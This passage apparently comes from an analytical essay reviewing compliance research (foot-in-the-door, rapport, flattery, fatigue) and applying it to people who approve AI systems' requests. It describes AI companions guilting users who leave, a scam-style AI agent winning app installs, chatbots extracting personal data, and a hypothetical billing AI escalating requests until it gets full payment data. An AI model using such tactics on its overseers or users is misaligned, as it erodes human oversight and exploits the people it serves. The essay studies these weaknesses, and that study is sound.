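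*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications of the 1966 experiment, run in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. Compliance also fell between 2003 and 2013. According to the paper, nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. The original success in Palo Alto is therefore not enough reason to expect the technique to work in any particular setting. The Polish failure doesn't refute a small average effect, though, because an experiment of ordinary size will often miss one.

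Door-in-the-face has done better in direct replication. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment on the University of Cologne campus. Their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, reports that they put the original questions to 410 people and found almost the same pattern as in 1975. The sample was more than five times as large as the original, so the result is considerably more secure.

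However, Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, found that the technique had a small effect on whether people agreed to a request and no reliable effect on whether they then did what they had agreed to do. This limitation offers little protection to someone reviewing an AI system's requests, because the system can act as soon as the reviewer clicks "approve", whereas someone who agrees to a zoo trip can still stay at home.

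Timing can also reverse the effect. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that when the same person made a second request immediately after the first, people complied less often than if they had received no first request. They may have felt that they had done their share. An AI system often makes one request right after another, so the foot-in-the-door technique might backfire for it too. The reversal doesn't seem to happen when the second request continues the first, such as by asking further questions on the same topic.

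### Chatbots that ask for a small favour first

In *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) tested a continuing request of this kind. German participants asked a bank's chatbot whether they could use their debit card in the United States. The chatbot then asked half of them for a rating of one to five stars before asking everyone to fill in a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed by giving one version a name and having it make small talk.

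With the plain chatbot, 63% of people agreed to the questionnaire when it was the only request, and 77% did after first giving a rating. With the more human-like chatbot, agreement rose from 84% to 95%. Adam and colleagues describe people who gave a rating first as "more than twice as likely" to agree, but this comes from an odds ratio of 2.5. The share who agreed was only about a fifth higher with the plain chatbot and about an eighth higher with the human-like one.

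The gain may also be partly an artefact, because before the analysis the researchers removed 22 people who had declined to give a rating. People who won't click on a star are probably less willing than average to fill in a questionnaire, and the group that never received the small request kept all its unwilling members. Assuming the two groups were about the same size before this exclusion, the small request raised compliance by only about 3 percentage points if half of the 22 would have agreed to the questionnaire, and lowered it by about 9 points if none would have. Excluding them makes sense when testing how granting a small request affects a person, but it gives a misleading estimate of what a company gains by asking for one, since real customers can decline the small request too.

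Adam and colleagues also checked whether the small request worked better on people who felt more human contact with the chatbot, and found no sign that it did. They conclude that people were being consistent for their own sake, which suggests an AI requester doesn't need to seem like a person for the technique to work. But with 153 participants and compliance already close to 100% in one group, such a difference could easily have gone undetected. Participants also never had to fill in the questionnaire they agreed to, because the conversation ended whatever they answered.

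The experiment predates today's language models. Its chatbot followed a planned dialogue, so unlike a current system, it couldn't tailor its first request to the person. Several newer papers on AI and sequential requests don't measure people's responses. Siddique and Kwon (2025) propose how AI sales agents might use foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether language models, rather than people, give in.

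*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 1966 experiment with people simulated by a language model. The basic version produced no foot-in-the-door effect, and the simulated people cited privacy and security as reasons for their reluctance. After the researchers added components for emotion and self-image, 55.6% of those who had done the small favour agreed to the large one, close to the original 52.8%. This shows that researchers can build a simulation that matches a known result, but not how real people respond to an AI system, especially since the model's training data probably included descriptions of the experiment.

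### A sixth extension

Suppose the system that maintains the billing software spends an afternoon tracing a fault. It asks the reviewer for another hour with the error logs, then for 50 sample invoices, then 500, then every invoice from March, and then every invoice from the past year. She approves each request within a minute or two. The system then asks for the whole customer database, including payment details, and she approves that too, although she would have refused if it had been the first request of the day.

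That last statement needs checking before anyone explains it. If it is only her own prediction, it is weak evidence, because people in the phone experiments greatly overestimated how often they would refuse. The proper comparison is with similar reviewers who receive only the sixth request.

Experiments show that granting a small request can make people more likely to grant a larger, related one, though the average effect is modest. If 20 out of 100 reviewers would approve the database request when it came first, an increase of 10 percentage points would bring that to 30, and 70 would still refuse. Her approvals also resemble the favour in the most successful 1966 condition, because she actually did something each time rather than only promising to. But clicking a button takes less effort than answering eight questions, and she may hardly think of it as helping.

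The evidence is mixed on whether the effect survives when one requester asks six times in an afternoon. The experiment by Chartrand and colleagues suggests that the person being asked might lose patience, but the chatbot experiment suggests that this might not happen, provided each request continues the last. The chatbot experiment is also the only one of these in which an AI system made the requests, and the requests were only for a few minutes of people's time.

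The claim that five approvals weaken her resistance more than one is an extrapolation. Most of these experiments used a single small request, so we can't assume that each approval adds another 10 points. Milgram's participants did raise the voltage in many small steps, but he didn't run the comparison that would show how much the gradual increase contributed. Applying any of this to someone whose job is to refuse bad requests is also an extrapolation. After five approvals, she might see herself as a cooperative colleague, or as a careful reviewer who has so far had no reason to object.

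She may also have had a good reason to say yes. She had seen the system use each of the five extensions as it said it would, and she knew that the narrower searches hadn't found the fault. A reviewer who received the database request first would have known neither. But good behaviour with 500 invoices is only limited evidence of what the system would do with everyone's payment details.

An experiment could separate the effect of commitment from that of information by adding a group of reviewers who take over from a colleague just before the sixth request. They would read the full record of the colleague's five approvals and their results. If they refused the database request more often than reviewers who had given the first five approvals themselves, the difference would be due to commitment, since both groups would have the same information.

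## Rapport: how liking and trust affect compliance

A reviewer who took over from a colleague just before the sixth request would also differ from him because she wouldn't have spent the afternoon chatting with the system. If its messages had been friendly and had thanked him after each approval, he might have come to like it, and he might approve the database request partly for that reason.

Rapport is a felt connection with a conversation partner. Liking someone means enjoying their company, and similarity, such as a shared home town, is a common cause. People feel listened to when a partner pays attention to what they say and responds to it. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone, and researchers often separate trust in a person's competence from trust in their good intentions. These feelings tend to occur together, but people can trust a surgeon they dislike, or like a friend whose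 financial advice they wouldn't take.

A reviewer who wants to resist persuasion well should keep some trust in the system. If its last forty reports were accurate, she has a good reason to believe the next one, but a friendly tone is not a reason to believe it.

### Liking and trust between people

In *What a Coincidence!* (2004), Burger and colleagues led some students to believe that they shared a birthday with another student, who then asked them to read an eight-page essay and comment on it by the next day. About 62% agreed, compared with about 34% of those whose birthdays differed. A shared birthday has no bearing on whether a favour is worth doing, so the similarity itself seems to have increased compliance. But the experiment was small, and other early compliance effects of this size, such as the original foot-in-the-door result, have shrunk in later studies.

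Compliance that seems to come from liking can also have another cause. In Regan's *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance* (1971), an accomplice behaved either pleasantly or rudely, bought some participants a soft drink, and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. People who had received a drink bought about twice as many tickets, whether or not they liked him. Pleasant requesters have often been helpful too, so it is easy to mistake a feeling of obligation for the effect of liking. An AI billing system could create the same feeling of obligation by repairing faults before making a request.

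The evidence on trust and listening is less direct. In the email experiments described earlier, trust and compliance were both lower than in person, but emailed and in-person requests also differed in many other ways. Dolinski's short dialogues may have made people feel listened to, but that is only one possible explanation for their effect. Neither set of experiments measured the size of the effect of trust or listening alone.

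### A week on WhatsApp

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends someone by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, so the gangs evidently believe that rapport leads to compliance.

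The researchers then tested whether an AI system could build this trust. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each would chat with two partners. One partner was a staff member at the first author's university, and the other was an AI agent posing as a person. For seven days, participants texted both on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each. Both partners followed the same broad plan for building trust and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

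Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. People also trusted the AI more, based on an average of several standard questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection, but fell short of statistical significance for how reliable the partner seemed. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". Some suspected at times that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they weren't.

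These percentages correspond to about 10 people who complied with the AI and 4 who complied with the human. With so few participants, the true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human. If the results are treated as coming from two separate groups, the observed difference is 27 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 50.

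That calculation ignores that each person met both partners. A better test counts only the people who installed one app and not the other, but the two compliance rates aren't enough to work out how many did. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher, but at the usual 5% threshold, that is true only if all four installed both apps.

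The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. The researchers could have removed this problem by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

The study compared an AI agent built for this task with staff who weren't experienced persuaders. The staff had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their ordinary work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice, so the human rate probably underestimates what a criminal would achieve.

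Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 10 withdrew because they lacked time or interest. Those who stayed may have been the people who enjoyed the chats. Counting all 10 as refusing both requests would lower the compliance rates to about 31% and 13%.

Even if the difference in compliance is real, the study doesn't show that trust caused it. The AI got more trust and more compliance, but it also exchanged far more messages and made a different request. Participants rated their trust in an exit survey after the week of conversation, so agreeing to install an app may have affected the ratings. They also believed they were talking to a person. Someone who reviews an AI system's requests knows they come from an AI, and may form a weaker bond with it or feel less obliged by that bond.

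### Appeals to users who are leaving

AI companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, are the most obvious place to look for rapport with an AI that people know is an AI. Their makers usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. In five of them, an average of 37% of the replies used an emotional appeal or another manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none. The audit used a language model and prepared goodbyes instead of real users, and the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on an established relationship.

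To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, other people only read a goodbye and one of the replies (the neutral reply was slightly different), then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

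| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
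| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. But the plea, which relies most openly on a relationship, kept them for the shortest time of the five and made readers much more inclined to quit the app. The hint kept them longest, and in the conversations the researchers coded, everyone who continued after it showed curiosity. In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but guilt and enjoyment didn't. People may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot made them feel guilty, though.

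Politeness also helped keep people talking. In the coded conversations, all of which continued past the goodbye, people replied politely in about 43% and repeated that they wanted to leave in 75%. One participant reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". People feel a similar awkwardness when refusing a human, and some have hesitated to switch off a robot that begged them not to.

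If rapport made these tactics work, they should work better after a longer conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with another 1,160 people, who chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The length made no detectable difference. However, the companion used only the hint, which works through curiosity and so would not be expected to depend much on rapport. Ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is also not comparable to the months that some people spend with their own. The experiments show that a well-timed message can delay people who are trying to leave, even without much rapport.

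### Flattery and trust

Chatbots often praise people or agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants trusted a sycophantic model more than one that wasn't, rating it higher on both competence and integrity. The effect held across the personal traits the researchers checked, so it doesn't seem limited to especially gullible people.

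More flattery doesn't always produce more trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used an AI with its ordinary manner, an objective one, or one of two deliberately sycophantic ones. They trusted the ordinary version most, with an average of 4.26 on a five-point scale, ahead of both sycophantic versions and the objective one, which averaged 3.73. Tests had already shown the ordinary version to be fairly sycophantic, so people may have judged the objective version against the flattery they were used to.

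Praise can also undermine the trust an AI gains by agreeing with people. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 people in which the AI either complimented them or stayed neutral, and either did or didn't adapt to their opinions. Agreement raised trust when the AI was neutral, but when the AI complimented people, agreement seemed less authentic and lowered trust. A reviewer might therefore become suspicious of a system that praises every question she asks, but not of one that calmly concedes her points.

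Friendliness can also hide poor performance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Such trust would harm a reviewer's judgement because it went to the adviser that deserved it less.

None of these flattery studies shows whether people who trust a chatbot more also grant more of its requests. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) comes closer, because its malicious chatbots tried to get people to disclose personal information. A version that showed empathy and shared experiences collected significantly more of it than a benign chatbot did, yet people thought it almost as harmless. Some participants openly gave fictitious answers to two other malicious versions, but nobody did so with the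 empathetic one. Because the benign chatbot wasn't trying to extract information, comparing it with the empathetic one can't separate the effect of empathy from the effect of asking.

Interviews produced similar findings. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic. They also became suspicious when it offered sympathetic phrases instead of help, and one described feeling manipulated. These are people's own accounts of why they disclosed things, and the phone experiments showed that people are poor at predicting what they will do when asked.

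### Warmth and changed opinions

Rapport seems to contribute little when an AI system changes people's political views. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied more on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this wasn't a randomised test of listening, but the results show no sign of a large benefit.

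The researchers also slowed an AI system down and shortened its messages to match human debaters, which cut its persuasive effect by about 4 percentage points, although people rated it 7.5 points higher for seeming human. Ratings fell by about 12 points for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned, by about 7 points for feeling understood, and by about 6 points for enjoyment. Because people felt less understood, weaker rapport may explain part of the drop in persuasion. But the number of factual claims explains the differences between persuaders much better than rapport does, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found.

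In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) varied an AI assistant's warmth directly. They had 407 people read expert advice on a flood-defence budget for an invented city, then talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. Every version used the same arguments, but the warm ones added greetings, praise and emojis. Warmth didn't raise trust, and it made the assistant less persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, when the assistant was warm. But a warm assistant that also tailored its explanations to the person's job or hobbies was about as persuasive as the plain one.

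Emojis and phrases like "Great question" are a superficial form of rapport, and people already rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm. The experiment therefore shows that adding these touches to a single conversation does little to make an assistant more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about relationships that develop over weeks.

### Whether requests are different

Rapport probably matters more for requests than for opinions, because a person can privately disagree with a friend without harming the friendship, but refusing a friend's request means disappointing them. Rapport could make refusal more uncomfortable without making the request seem more justified. The billing reviewer might still think that full database access is excessive but approve it because she doesn't want to be difficult with a system she likes.

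Some evidence shows that the approaches that best change people's opinions aren't the best at getting them to comply with requests. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. In the second, supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. So the finding that warmth adds little to political persuasion may not apply to requests.

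Still, something other than information must explain the signatures, and it needn't be rapport, since none of the eight strategies aimed to build it. All eight raised signatures by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 percentage points, which suggests that being asked in conversation matters more for a small request than the approach used.

The link between rapport and donations depends on how one examines it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of eight AI fundraisers, then asked how much of a notional €10 they would donate to an invented wildlife charity. Each extra point of trust in the fundraiser was associated with donating about €0.97 more, and each extra point of closeness with about €1.00 more. Taken alone, these figures suggest that rapport increases donations.

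But people who care about wildlife may both give more and think better of whoever asks them. The randomised part of the experiment avoids this problem. In it, people trusted the pessimistic fundraisers slightly less than the optimistic ones and thought them less competent, yet tended to give them more. The difference in donations was small and at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence that pessimism works, but it shows why the correlation between trust and giving can't establish whether trust makes people give more.

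The flood-defence experiment also counts somewhat against the idea that rapport matters more for what people do. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and the assistant's warmth made no detectable difference to that share. However, the assistant never asked them to reject the budget, so nobody had to refuse a request. In the WhatsApp study, resisting did mean refusing a partner the participant had talked to for a week. Its result is the most favourable to rapport, but the two partners differed in too many other ways to attribute this result to rapport alone.

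A better test would vary rapport at random and keep the request the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial with most of this design. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to AI models that sought a relationship with them to different degrees, and the participants talked with the models for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end of a similar trial, each model could argue for one opinion and make one request, using the same words for everyone. If rapport affects compliance with requests more than agreement with opinions, the more relationship-seeking models should gain clearly more compliance but little or no extra agreement.

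Two additions would make the result more useful for oversight. First, some participants should receive a request they ought to refuse and others one they ought to grant, to test whether rapport makes people agree to everything or only to reasonable requests. Second, an unfamiliar AI system should make the request to another group after the four weeks. If that group complied just as often, the four weeks would have made people more agreeable towards AI systems in general, rather than towards the one they knew. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, whereas the WhatsApp study had 22 in total.

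## Fatigue and time pressure

A reviewer may approve an AI system's request because she is worn out or has no time to examine it, even if she doesn't particularly like the system and owes it nothing. Fatigue and time pressure often occur together, but they work differently. Fatigue makes it harder to keep thinking of objections and pressing them, so a reviewer at the end of a long shift may run out of questions even with an hour to spare. Time pressure leaves that ability intact, but a fresh reviewer with thirty seconds may not have time to ask the good questions she has.

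### Self-control as a limited resource

For years, the best-known explanation of why tired people give in was ego depletion, a theory that Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. It treats self-control as a limited supply that every effortful act draws on. Turning down a polite request takes self-control because it means overriding a habit of being agreeable. The theory therefore predicts that people will comply more often after a demanding task, even if the task is unrelated to the request.

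Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009) used the theory in *Acts of Benevolence* to explain why techniques such as foot-in-the-door work. They proposed that responding to the first request uses up self-control, and that people then fall back on simple rules, such as returning favours or helping people they like. In their first experiment, with 39 students, 74% of those who had first answered 20 questions about their eating habits agreed to keep a food diary for two weeks, compared with 40% of those who were only asked to keep the diary.

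Commitment could explain that result just as well, so two later experiments used tasks unrelated to the request. In one, 108 students crossed out every letter "e" on a page of text. Half then did the same on a second page, while the others followed complicated new rules about which ones to leave. The experimenter did some students a favour by excusing them from a dull mathematics test, then asked everyone how long they would volunteer as a research assistant. In the other experiment, 100 students traced figures for four minutes, either normally or with their non-dominant hand while watching it in a mirror. Some were then complimented before being asked to take part in future studies.

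| Situation | After the demanding task | After the easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Favour from the experimenter | 96 minutes volunteered | 42 minutes volunteered |
| No favour | 43 minutes volunteered | 43 minutes volunteered |
| Compliment | 88.5% agreed | 65.4% agreed |
| No compliment | 70.8% agreed | 87.5% agreed |

The demanding task raised compliance only when the requester had first done the participant a favour or complimented them. If this is right, a tired reviewer is most at risk from a system that has just fixed something for her or praised her work.

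However, each group had only about 25 people, and the compliment result barely reached statistical significance. Without the compliment, the demanding task seems to have lowered compliance by 17 percentage points. That difference wasn't significant, but it was nearly as large as the 23-point increase that Fennis and colleagues counted as support for the theory.

### The large replications

Psychologists often report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recount in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their meta-analysis of published depletion experiments gave a d of 0.62. With an effect that size, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Another team found signs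 that small studies had inflated this average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, then ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. They found an effect of d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Dang (2016) objected that the task may not have depleted anyone. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to override the habit, whereas the replication gave participants complicated rules without first building a habit.

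A second project answered this objection. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked specialists in depletion to propose the tasks. They also put the habit back into the letter-crossing task. Vohs led the project and Fennis's laboratory took part, so two of the three researchers behind the compliance experiments helped to test the theory. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect size (d) was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. In the laboratories that measured persistence, people who had done the demanding task gave up on an unsolvable puzzle 27 seconds sooner than the others, who kept at it for nearly 17 minutes. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, most often because they made too many errors in the letter-crossing task, weren't native speakers of the laboratory's language or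 used their phones. Including everyone gave a d of 0.08, which was statistically significant but tiny.

Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the second project does not settle the question. The project's data give some reason for caution, because the demanding task hardly tired people. Those who did it rated their fatigue at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 in the other group. The effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, but this finding was exploratory, and people gave the ratings after the final task, so doing badly on it may have made them feel tired.

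The replications are good evidence that a few minutes of mental effort barely affect self-control, but they provide little evidence about eight hours of work. Neither project measured compliance, so neither repeated the experiments by Fennis and colleagues. Still, the effect of letter-crossing on students who had received a favour was a d of 1.16, about twenty times what Vohs and colleagues found for self-control in general. A small early experiment is much more likely to have overestimated the effect than to have found an exception that large.

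### A night without sleep

Sleep loss is a more drastic way to tire someone, and its effects don't depend on whether depletion theory is right. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had 88 people do computer tasks and warned them not to press the Escape key because it would delete data. Participants later spent a night in the laboratory, either sleeping or staying awake. In the morning, the researchers asked each of them to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. Half of those who had stayed awake signed it, compared with 18% of those who had slept.

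The researchers repeated the request to anyone who had declined. By then, 39% of the rested group and 68% of the sleep-deprived group had agreed. Repeating the request added about 21 percentage points among rested people, not far short of the 32 points that a lost night's sleep added to agreement with the first request. Asking again after a refusal can therefore work for an AI system even when the reviewer is rested.

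*How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes sleep-deprived people as "five times more likely" to sign a false confession, though the review calls the experimental evidence preliminary. The figure seems to be an odds ratio. In the experiment by Frenda and colleagues, sleep-deprived participants had about 4.5 times the odds of signing at the first request, but less than three times the probability.

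A signature also doesn't show whether the accusation persuaded the person who signed. Some may have wondered whether they had hit the key without noticing, especially after a night awake. Others may have known the statement was false and signed so that they could go home. Signing carried no real penalty. Few overseers work after 24 hours without sleep, although an engineer woken by a fault at three in the morning may be in a similar state.

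Real-world false confessions often follow very long interrogations. The review reports an average of 16 hours in proven cases, whereas police investigators in a 2007 survey by Kassin and colleagues put their typical interrogation at 1.6 hours. *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions, also lists long and repeated interrogation as risk factors. But resistance itself makes interrogations longer, because officers stop when a suspect confesses and continue when an innocent person holds out. Longer interrogations also contain more accusations and more pressure, so the effect of tiredness is hard to isolate. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* attributes confessions to exhausted self-regulation, but this explanation borrows from depletion theory, so it adds no independent support.

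### Parole hearings before a break

The best-known evidence that fatigue affects decisions comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by its end. After a break for food, the rate returned to about 65%. The paper suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of denying the request.

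This reading assumes that similar cases came up early and late. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, learned from people involved in the hearings that the order wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won parole less often at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

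Another problem, raised by Glöckner (2016) in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, is that favourable rulings took longer than refusals. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick refusals, even if nobody is tired. His simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the decline in favourable rulings. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, though a smaller effect is still possible.

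If the study were sound, it would suggest that tired people favour the easier option, not that they tend to say yes. The judges refused more often because that kept things as they were and took less work. A tired reviewer of an AI system's requests may drift towards approval for the same reason, since one click lets the work continue, while a refusal has to be explained and brings another message to answer. If refusing were easier, fatigue might make the reviewer too strict instead.

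### Watching for something rare

People also get worse at noticing things during long periods of monitoring. Norman Mackworth began studying this in Britain during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

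Researchers have since found this decline in many monitoring tasks, but they disagree about its cause. Sustained attention may be tiring, or boredom may let the mind wander. Some of the decline may also come from stricter standards, because people who have learned that signals are rare want to be surer before they report one.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without a long shift. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An overseer who sees hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one faces both problems. But neither experiment involved anyone arguing with the watcher, so they tested whether people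 notice a bad request, not whether they give in after noticing it.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, ask permission before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both articles explain why Anthropic developed an automatic reviewer to replace most of the prompts.

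To show that fatigue led a user to approve bad requests, researchers need to know which requests were bad and whether the same person judged better when rested. A high approval rate isn't enough evidence, because if 97 out of 100 requests are reasonable, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can evidently say no. But plans come up less often than commands and are easier to read, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a different approach. The contrast with commands suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show why.

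The company's experiment with planted commands is more informative because the right answer was known. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

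The decline fits both fatigue and the monitoring research. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. More importantly, fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. If everyone had kept up the early refusal rate, the overall rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so most of the failure has some other cause. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and the experiment supports a product that Anthropic sells. An independent test with people's own files would be more convincing.

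Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason to doubt that the number of prompts is the main problem. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw only 10.9 prompts on average but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

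The second group refused less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more prompts meant less resistance. Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts for it, so those who answered were more permissive. Yet about 60% of all overreaching actions in the second group went through, whether or not they led to a prompt. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the reason. Also, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

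Even well-rested people may approve a request because they can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving AI agents and users' files. It attributed 80 of them partly to users who had switched off approval prompts and 31 partly to prompts that didn't show the effect of a command. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

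People who approve actions quickly can still be careful about other things. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the risk evidently doesn't guarantee a careful check, since developers who knew of incidents involving agents had higher odds of approving actions this way (odds ratio 2.76), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

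Some experienced users have deliberately changed how they supervise AI agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study as reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This may be sensible for changes they can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent customer data to someone outside the company.

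Work pressure can have the same result as fatigue. A developer who isn't tired may still approve an agent's commands because her team is waiting for a release. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust.

### Distraction and weak arguments

In the first studies of how people respond without a chance to object, social psychologists distracted them while they listened. Counterarguing, or producing objections to what one hears, aloud or silently, takes attention. In *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) played students a message about tuition fees while an X flashed in different parts of a screen. The students had to record where each X appeared, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. Some students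 heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones.

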